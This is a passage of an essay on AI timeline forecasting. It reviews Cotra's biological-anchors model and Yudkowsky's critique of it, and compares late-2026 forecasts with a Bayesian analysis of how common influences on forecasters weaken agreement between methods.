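| Brain-sized network, feedback in years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

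The childhood figure is the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second multiplied by the billion or so seconds it takes to grow up. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ operations a second for each animal. This treats every animal as a nematode worm, since other animals hardly affect the total. The weights add up to 90 per cent, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the other 10 per cent covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

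In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the number of operations needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, until it approached 1 per cent of GDP. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the falling cost meets the rising budget. Combining the anchors gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

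### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes his case in an invented dialogue with Hans Moravec, a character called OpenPhil and several others. When OpenPhil mentions that one of the model's inputs covers algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky's character says he had been wondering what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let the model hit thirty years so exactly. He suspects that the inputs were loose enough to give many dates, and that a sense of what sounds reasonable determined which one came out.

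Cotra's inputs were loosely constrained. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her median as 2050 on her best guess, 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones. The inputs she considered defensible therefore put the median anywhere from twenty to seventy years after her 2020 forecast. Alexander changed several inputs in her spreadsheet and moved the median only from 2052 to 2065, but some of his changes made AI cheaper and others made it more expensive, so they partly cancelled out. None of this shows that anyone chose inputs to reach a customary answer.

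The OpenPhil character has a good reply to Yudkowsky, which is that the same method would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years. Such a method makes a fixed-date forecast, with a slope of 0, and its target was thirty years away only because Cotra happened to be writing in 2020. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who applies a method to the past already knows which trends continued, and can choose those trends without noticing.

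### The case against biological comparisons

Most of the dialogue doesn't depend on Platt's law. Yudkowsky mainly argues that the resources a brain uses are a poor guide to what a machine will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to appear once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand that difference less well.

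He argues that predicting when AI will arrive requires knowing how much computing power will be available, how fast knowledge of AI will grow, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be extrapolated from past trends. Moravec did this almost perfectly in 1988, but his predicted date for AI, which readers still dispute, was wrong anyway.

Cotra accounted for growing knowledge by assuming that the number of operations needed halves at a steady rate. Yudkowsky thinks progress comes from new methods that use computation differently. Steady halving would imply that researchers using 2006 techniques could have matched any 2021 AI result with about fifty times as much computing power, which he finds absurd.

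The best defence of Cotra's forecast came from readers. Carl Shulman argued that forecasters should focus mostly on hardware, because computing power had grown by many factors of ten and research labour by only a few, and because more hardware also helps people find better algorithms. Paul Christiano cited a comparison of chess programs which found that modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer championship with about fifty times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of much more than a thousand. He added that algorithms mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs can't be scaled up that far. Human-level AI is more like the second case, because it is beyond existing programs, so the chess evidence supports Cotra less than it first seems to.

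Yudkowsky also believed that Cotra's date was too late. OpenPhil objects that he can't call an estimate meaningless and also say which way it errs. He grants that there is "some justice to that" but answers that the method gives almost no information about dates, and that he expects AI sooner for separate reasons.

### A quip or an argument?

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the comments that a big crux was whether Platt's law is true. He read Yudkowsky as saying that hidden biases had influenced the choice of inputs. If forecasters typically predicted ten or sixty years, there would be less reason to suspect a bias towards thirty. Adam Shimi strongly disagreed, arguing that every real argument would survive without the law. Platt's name appears only six times in about 20,000 words, and the OpenPhil character rebukes Yudkowsky for the line about tunable parameters, which suggests that Yudkowsky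 knew the line was an unfair jab.

Shimi is right about the arguments from energy use and from new methods, which do not depend on Platt's law. But the charge that the inputs were skewed towards a customary answer needs some evidence that there is a custom. Yudkowsky also seems to have meant the law seriously, since later in the dialogue he gives its persistence as part of his "actual sense of indignation".

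Kokotajlo pointed to the AI Impacts graph of past predictions, and Matthew Barnett drew a line on it thirty years ahead of the date of each forecast. Judging by eye, Barnett thought the line fit well enough for a half-joking law. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, doubted that a proper trend line would be so close to it, so Barnett fitted one. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Barnett conceded that the result didn't look great for the law, and that the trend line put the date more than thirty years away for a forecast made in 2020. He then removed every prediction of a date after 2100, a cut he called arbitrary, and got a better fit with a median of 25 years.

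That defense is weak. Removing the most distant dates is bound to shorten the typical distance, which was still 25 years afterward. Even a perfect fit would not have shown how Cotra arrived at her own number.

Alexander noticed in 2022 that the classic examples don't match the law very well either. He counted 22 years for Moravec (1988 to 2010), 22 for Kurzweil (2001 to 2023) and 30 for Vinge, who knew of Platt's remark and may have been joking. Cotra's figure was 32. The figures for Moravec and Kurzweil fall inside the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year range, but each depends on which date is used. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power in 2023, but he expected human-level AI in 2029. Using the 2029 date gives 28 years for Kurzweil, the later reading of Moravec gives about 40, and the midpoint of Vinge's range gives 24.

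### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky had mistaken what the model was for. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued it as a rough limit on how late transformative AI would arrive. He argued that if a brute-force route becomes affordable by some year, people will probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then. Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force route would work at all, and if it doesn't, the argument gives no limit. Cotra herself had used the result as a central estimate, because she thought that obstacles the model left out, such as a shortage of suitable training data, roughly balanced the cheaper routes.

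Karnofsky also answered the point about watts. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines had reached insect-like abilities using about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure existed. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions.

On Platt's law, he noted that his own median was forty years away and that several people who had drawn on the same model had medians of fifteen years or less, so the method didn't force anyone to forecast thirty years. He added that "a few decades" would prove to have been a good forecast over the previous few decades if AI arrived around 2060, as he then expected, and a better one if it arrived earlier. By that standard, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for 1988, when most people would have said that human-level AI was not in sight.

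However, one admission in Karnofsky's reply helps his critics. He wrote that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tended to adjust their dates in a conservative direction because the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts something so dramatic. The model does not determine how large that adjustment should be. A reader replied that the burden is reversed for decisions, since people who expect AI late can easily put off preparing for it. Karnofsky agreed and said he often acted as though ten to fifteen years were left.

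### What went wrong in the forecast

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. The date came ten years earlier after two years had passed, a slope of −5, whereas a rolling thirty-year horizon would have moved it to about 2052. She had decided that AI able to automate most AI research would count as transformative, because it would soon produce the remaining capabilities. Such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the anchors that required less training compute more plausible.

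The fullest post-mortem is Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Alexander thought a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible by then, although most of Cotra's premises had held up. AI had improved mainly through more computation, as she had assumed, and her forecast of spending was close. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements to check Cotra's model and a successor that Davidson published in 2023. The table below gives the main figures, and the assumed growth in computation is calculated from the other two rows.

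| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| The two combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithms had therefore improved by about 200 per cent a year, when Cotra had assumed about 30. A simple sum shows how much this matters. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, so the anchors at 10³³ were ten factors of ten away in 2020. The time needed to close that gap is

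*10 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 18 years*

at the assumed rate, and

*10 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 10 years*

at the measured one. Cotra's median was later than the 2038 this implies, since she also gave weight to larger requirements and expected spending to slow.

In 2022, Alexander was nervous that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though the anchors differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. The same arithmetic explains this. At the assumed growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years, so even huge disagreements about which biological anchor to use move it by only a few decades. An error in the growth rate isn't reduced in this way, because it compounds every year.

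Davidson's successor model allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it, it gave 2030. Alexander is pleased that this matches current opinion, but critics say the model followed the forecasts of its day, so agreement with today's forecasts is a poor test of it. The forecasts of 2030 and 2052 cannot yet be checked against events.

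### An honest error or a respectable answer

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition programs by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every sixteen months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a goal nobody could yet measure than on image recognition, which had a clear benchmark that many researchers were working on directly. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step, and that she had spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components.

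Alexander calls this an honest mistake. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks, and is slow on easy tasks where people have already made the obvious improvements. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task compared with building the best AI of the day.

A reader of Alexander's review suggested instead that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader saw this as the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not as deceit. As evidence, the reader pointed to the 2022 revision, which Cotra had said came mostly from further thought and conversation rather than from events, and which moved in the same direction as opinion around her. The revision also relied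 on several changes unrelated to the algorithm figure, so there were many other parts of the model she could have adjusted. Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less, because hardly any other data on algorithms existed and most of the other inputs were about right.

The simple sum gives a rough idea of how much Cotra's adjustment could have delayed the forecast. Replacing her figure with Hernandez and Brown's own shortens the eighteen years to fifteen. Using the measured rate for algorithms instead shortens them to eleven, and using the measured growth in computation removes about one more. Her adjustment therefore added about three years, and relying on an unsuitable study added about four. Three years is far too little to account for a median in the 2050s.

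Her spending forecast also counts against the idea that she shaded her numbers to seem respectable. A billion dollars for a single training run sounded absurd in 2020, when the most expensive runs cost a few million, and someone anxious to seem sensible would have lowered the figure. Alexander concedes, however, that the smaller errors all pointed the same way as the large one. Three independent errors would all point the same way by chance one time in four, so this is only weak evidence of bias.

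Honest error seems the better explanation for the size of the miss, though some of it seems to come from a conservative lean that was partly declared. Neither explanation requires an attraction to the number thirty. The model's confidence is harder to excuse, because it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because Cotra entered quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values rather than ranges.

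### The rejoinder, and Open Philanthropy's beliefs

In 2026 a critic disputed Alexander's view that the problem was one bad input. The critic argued that rough estimates work when each step is off by a factor of about two, because some of the errors cancel. With five such steps, the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one step has no connection with reality, the others can't correct it. The critic saw counting the computation done by prehistoric worms as the sign that the process had lost that connection. The highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, but the critic didn't think this justified the method. An economist could also get a sensible forecast of ordinary growth by averaging the Second Coming with an alien landing, and the economist should still be fired for forecasting that way.

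The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that no paradigm shift had occurred. AI companies had begun using much more computation for each answer, which produced large gains without the usual growth in training. Another participant thought this had added about two years of progress almost for free, but that the cost of running such models would soon limit it. The change gives some support to Yudkowsky's view of how progress happens, though it is much smaller than the shift to a new kind of AI that he seemed to have in mind.

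The critic judged that Yudkowsky had won on results. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer to present opinion, but it was vague enough to be hard to get wrong. In 2021 he had declined to name a median year and said only that his behaviour implied one "well before 2050".

By late 2025, when he published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky had extended his criticism of the model to the people who paid for it. He wrote that he believed a median of thirty years or more had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants, and he asked insiders to correct him. He would not accept evidence that staff could voice other views, because he wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines had held real power over money or publicity before ChatGPT came out.

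One respondent, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "about thirty years" was a fair summary of the funder's position around 2020, but doubted that this affected technical grants much, because people generally prefer to plan for AI arriving early, when their work could make the most difference. Open Philanthropy staff had refused to tell the centre what they believed because they feared that grantees would copy them.

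The respondents also discussed Davidson's successor model, which forecast an earlier date. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT appeared, which might suggest that the organization had waited until short timelines were respectable. An engineer on the project replied that the basic model had existed since at least December 2021 and that the team had spent the year before publication adding features, getting feedback and checking the model.

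Another reply described a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared that speaking openly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. If that account is right, some published dates were later than informed people privately expected because of this fear, not a wish to look respectable.

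Newer models no longer use the brain as a reference point. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that the AI Futures Project's model bases its estimate of the computation needed to automate coding on the measured length of tasks that AIs can complete. Forecasters still have to judge how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers.

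## What agreement among today's forecasting methods is worth

When several methods that could easily have disagreed give similar dates, that is normally a good reason to believe them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when AI will automate coding in three ways, got similar dates from all three, and became slightly more confident. But the agreement would mean little if the forecasters had unknowingly chosen inputs that produced a date they already found reasonable. Yudkowsky criticized a single model on these grounds in 2021, and the same criticism could now apply to several methods at once.

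### The estimates in late 2026

The earliest estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model, which is based on computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reran the model in November after METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had studied the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They kept only the simulated futures with that speed-up in November 2026, and among these the median arrival date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. The term means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

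80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, extrapolates the length of technical tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability. That length was about three hours in September and had been doubling every four months. At that rate, AI would reach tasks of one working month (about 167 hours) in August 2028, after 5.8 doublings over 23 months. It would reach tasks of two working years in early 2030, after 10.4 doublings.

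The other methods give later dates. In mid-2026 the Metaculus forecast for general AI was November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, or about 2057 without that condition. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself so rapidly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. In his 2026 essay arguing for broad timelines, Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

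| Method | Date of estimate | What is to arrive | Median or projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation-based model | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | February 2027 |
| Extrapolation of task length | October 2026 | AI that completes month-long, then multi-year, technical tasks | 2028, then 2029–2030 |
| Crowd forecast | Mid-2026 | General AI that passes a set of tests | November 2030 |
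| Expert survey | Spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050 if before 2100, otherwise about 2057 |
| Individual expert (Ord) | 2026 | AI that transforms the world | 2038 |
| Individual expert (Erdil) | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

These dates span thirty years. The three earliest are within four years of one another, but they are for narrower targets than human-level AI: research on AI, technical tasks with clear goals, and a set of tests. An AI that could do AI research might quickly produce one that could do everything else. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with later dates mostly dispute the step from AI research to other work. They expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow it, and METR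 studied only AI research.

The expert panel's date is late partly because its members don't expect the trend in task length to continue. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best AI could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80 per cent success. Reaching eight hours would take another 2.4 doublings, which puts it at about February 2027 if task length doubles every four months, or September 2027 at the older rate of seven months. The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030.

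The wording of the panel's AGI question may also have pushed the date back. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, and experts might argue about that for years after the system appeared. A question that asks people to predict other people's opinions is easy to misread. The institute had already had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel's first results, after readers found an error of this kind.

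Ord argues that because experts disagree, everyone should spread their probabilities widely. Informed people from different fields differ by decades, so anyone who gives a narrow range must think their peers have almost no chance of being closer to right. Ord's own 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred. Many of the experts also have wide ranges, so a table of medians makes them look further apart than they are. Kokotajlo's range, for example, ran from 2027 to after 2050.

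This is good advice for someone who has to plan. But it protects less against a shared mistake, because blending many experts' ranges doesn't correct for an influence that has shifted all of them.

### Multiplying the odds

A simple calculation shows how much a shared influence matters. Suppose that four methods each have a 50 per cent chance of pointing to the decade from 2027 to 2036 if human-level AI is due then, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. A method that points there is five times as likely to do so in the first case as in the second. If the methods make their errors independently, the chance that all four point there is

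*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625* if AI is due in that decade, and

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001* if it is not.

The first number is 625 times the second, so anyone who sees the agreement should multiply their earlier odds by 625. If they had given AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in that decade, their odds would rise from 1 to 4 to about 156 to 1, a probability of more than 99 per cent.

Now suppose there may be a common pull, meaning anything that moves all four methods together whatever the truth is. If the pull exists, it puts all four in this decade with a chance of 0.3, whether or not AI is due. Someone who thinks the pull is as likely as not must average the two possibilities, and the chance of agreement becomes

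*0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.181* if AI is due, and

*0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.150* if it is not.

The ratio is now only 1.2, and the 20 per cent rises to 23. The same sum with other assumptions gives these results:

| Chance of a common pull | Chance that the pull puts all four in this decade | Factor for the odds | A 20% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 625 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 21 | 84% |
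| 10% | 0.3 | 2.9 | 42% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 4.1 | 51% |

A small suspicion of a pull weakens the evidence so much because four independent methods would agree on the wrong decade by accident only one time in ten thousand. Even an unlikely pull is therefore a better explanation of a false agreement. Agreement should also make people more suspicious. Someone who began with a 20 per cent chance of AI in that decade and a 10 per cent chance of a pull should raise the chance of a pull to 73 per cent when all four methods agree. With the same initial suspicion, agreement between two methods would multiply the odds of AI in that decade by 6.5, more than agreement among four does, because two methods free of any pull agree fairly often and four seldom would.

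The bottom row covers the case in which forecasts are pulled towards some other distance from the present. A habit of saying "15 to 30 years" would put a forecast made in 2026 between 2041 and 2056, so it would rarely lead four methods to agree on a date before 2037. Such agreement is then better evidence, though its factor of 4.1 is still less than the 5 that one independent method would provide.

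The real methods don't agree as well as the imaginary ones. Three of them (the computation-based model, the extrapolation of task length and the crowd forecast) point to the decade from 2027 to 2036, and the expert survey doesn't. A miss has a chance of 0.5 if AI is due in that decade and 0.9 if it isn't, so with independent errors the factor is

*5 × 5 × 5 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 69*.

If the three early methods draw so heavily on the same evidence that they really amount to one, it is

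*5 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 2.8*.

The inputs are illustrative, and a real pull would probably move some methods more than others. The results still show that independence matters far more than the number of methods.

### What the early methods have in common

The three methods that agreed in August all served to estimate how capable an AI must be to automate coding. One extrapolated task length, another the revenue of the leading AI company, and the AI Futures Project's favourite was "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, so the time needed is

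*5 months × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months*,

which gives May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date of automated coding |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's surveys of its staff | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | Spring 2030 |

Quite different inputs lead to a date within about two and a half years, because at this speed the trend soon reaches almost any plausible requirement. The huge range of biological anchors produced a fairly narrow range of dates for the same reason. Revenue is another example. 80,000 Hours guesses that AI able to do most remote work would earn about $10 trillion a year, a hundred times the income of frontier AI companies in 2026. If revenue triples every year, it will reach that level in about four years,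 and a tenfold error in the guess would change the date by only about two years.

Several extrapolations can agree because every trend is steep, even without any psychological pull on the forecasters. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found the right requirement for human-level AI. All the methods will be wrong if they omit a requirement, such as the ability to learn an unfamiliar job over several months, that AI can't meet by continuing the present trends.

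The methods also depend on the same supply of computing power. 80,000 Hours expects growth in that supply to slow after about 2028, because AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories and on lithography machines from a single company, ASML. The computing power available for training, which has recently grown three- to fivefold a year, might then grow by only 50 per cent a year. The AI Futures Project's model allows for a gradual slowdown, but simply extending the trend in task length does not.

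The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, longer than the survey data suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster placed their dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected this after checking the numbers more closely and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Deferring to well-informed people can make each forecast better, but it makes agreement between the forecasts less informative.

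The November update shows how one source can affect many methods at once. Besides the full model, Lifland and colleagues tried several simpler ones, including some that extrapolated researchers' judgement, the speed-up that staff report, and the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic. Their dates for a superhuman AI researcher fell between 2027 and mid-2028. METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else, and several of the calculations started from its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. If that estimate is too high, many of the dates are too early.

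Tadepalli thinks the figure probably overstates what AI contributed. METR's report doesn't rule out that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, as a company naturally would if AI made them more productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated speed-ups in their own work as high as twelvefold. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to avoid going back to an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

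### An old habit at a new distance

The old habit of predicting human-level AI in 15 to 30 years can't by itself explain dates between 2027 and 2030. If forecasters were only following that habit, their methods should now be converging on 2041 to 2056. Only the expert survey's conditional date of 2050 falls in that range, though Erdil's 2040 is close.

Forecasters may have a more general habit of settling on whatever distance the people around them find reasonable, which was about two decades in 1965 and could be about three years in 2026. This explanation is harder to test because it fits a cluster of forecasts at any distance. If it is right, forecasters will change their dates together, and more often in response to a change in opinion than to results they could have checked earlier.

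Forecasters tend to revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) traces the medians of fifteen forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, but admits to having a feeling about which way its own will go.

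Shared news would also produce this pattern, and the forecasters had plenty of it. For example, Greenblatt (2025) explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. By August, AI might have been completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time, but it wasn't. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, but there had been no large jump. Someone who moves their date later after a specific prediction fails is learning from evidence, and others who moved theirs later that year may have had the same good reason.

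The reaction to METR's report is better evidence that forecasters influence one another's dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the November revisions but thinks many should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their work was speeding up. Mowshowitz worries that some people are now going too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half. Tadepalli finds the revisions too quick and suspiciously one-sided. Forecasters had good reason to wait for an outside organisation to confirm what the companies said, because the companies benefit from seeming to make fast progress. But if much of the report was not new, its effect on so many dates suggests that forecasters also wait for respected colleagues to move first.

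Forecasters also adjust their models' output by feel. With Halstead's inputs, the August model gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030. Halstead wrote that this "feels too confident" and reduced it to 60 per cent. The team acknowledges in a footnote to the August update that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. It tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs for uplift.

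The best argument against a strong pull is how widely forecasters still disagree. Kokotajlo and Erdil know the same research and move in overlapping circles, yet after years of public argument their dates are more than a decade apart. In the calculation above, the pull brings every method into line, but real social pressure has not done that. It may be stronger within small groups such as the AI Futures Project. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's AGI dates were about four years apart in spring 2026, but in November both, like their co-authors, thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A pull that affects only some methods would do less damage than the 1.2 in the table suggests.

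### Forecasts that have already come due

Dates for human-level AI are still open, but the same people have made many short-range forecasts. Epoch AI compared the median answers of 421 forecasters with events at the end of 2025:

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems solved | 88% | 81% |
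| Professional cybersecurity challenges solved | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer completed | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected AI to do every task better than people by about 2030, but they generally did not overestimate its short-term progress. Their forecasts were too high for the software score and public concern, and too low for several other results. Those who expected such AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can predict next year's scores well and still think, as Erdil does, that high scores are weak evidence that AI can do a whole job.

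Over the following months, most of the forecasting errors were underestimates of progress. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of the same hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but AI was already solving 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted progress that was too fast on most measures, forecast a yearly revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

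Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but someone who wanted to sound reasonable would do the same, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart. If forecasters do feel drawn to moderate-sounding answers, this has recently made their forecasts too cautious. That doesn't make the forecasts any more independent of each other, but it counts against the idea that the early dates come mainly from hype.

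The computation-based model has a mixed record. In August 2026 even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. METR's report three months later seemed to imply a speedup of that size. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was badly wrong about the present and are looking for the fault in it, while Tadepalli's objections support the view that the figure of 1.7 is too high. In either case, the model's 2027 date does not deserve much weight as separate evidence.

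### Observations that would separate the two explanations

Forecasters could test how much judgement contributes by publishing a model's code and inputs, then changing nothing except to add new measurements. If the predicted date stays the same, or moves as the measurements require, the model is tracking something other than its authors' opinions. If the frozen version drifts away from current opinion while a version the authors revise stays close to it, a common influence is more likely to be drawing the forecasts together. The November rerun partly met this standard, because Lifland and colleagues kept the old ranges of inputs and only discarded simulations that didn't fit METR's figures.

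*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is another fixed reference. In August 2026 its authors judged that events were moving at about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would put automated coding in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, it would come in early 2028. But they still have to decide what to measure. That August they dropped some old predictions from the comparison and lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers when the scenario began. An outside group could choose the measures beforehand and do the scoring.

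A survey could directly measure how much other people's dates influence forecasters by showing half its respondents the latest medians from well-known forecasters and the other half only data on AI systems. The gap between the two halves' dates would show roughly how far published dates move people. Modellers could run a similar test by giving the same data to separate teams and comparing their choices of inputs before anyone calculated a date. Experienced forecasters already know one another's views, so newcomers with technical training would make better subjects.

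Some of the disagreement between methods should be resolved within about a year. If AI completes eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the autumn of 2027, the extrapolation of task length will have been more accurate than the expert panel, whose median forecast was 2030. METR may have trouble measuring this, because the best models already do well on its tasks and it can't write harder ones fast enough. The result would also cover only technical work. Erdil and others who doubt that such tasks represent ordinary jobs would change their minds only if AI could manage long projects with vague goals.

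The dates themselves can be checked as the years pass. 80,000 Hours argues that either AI will become good enough to sustain its own progress by about 2028 to 2032, or progress will slow as money, chips and researchers run short, and the yearly chance of AGI will fall. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2033, anyone who accepts that argument now should then have a much longer horizon, and anyone who still predicts AGI within "a few years" will need to explain why the shortages didn't matter.
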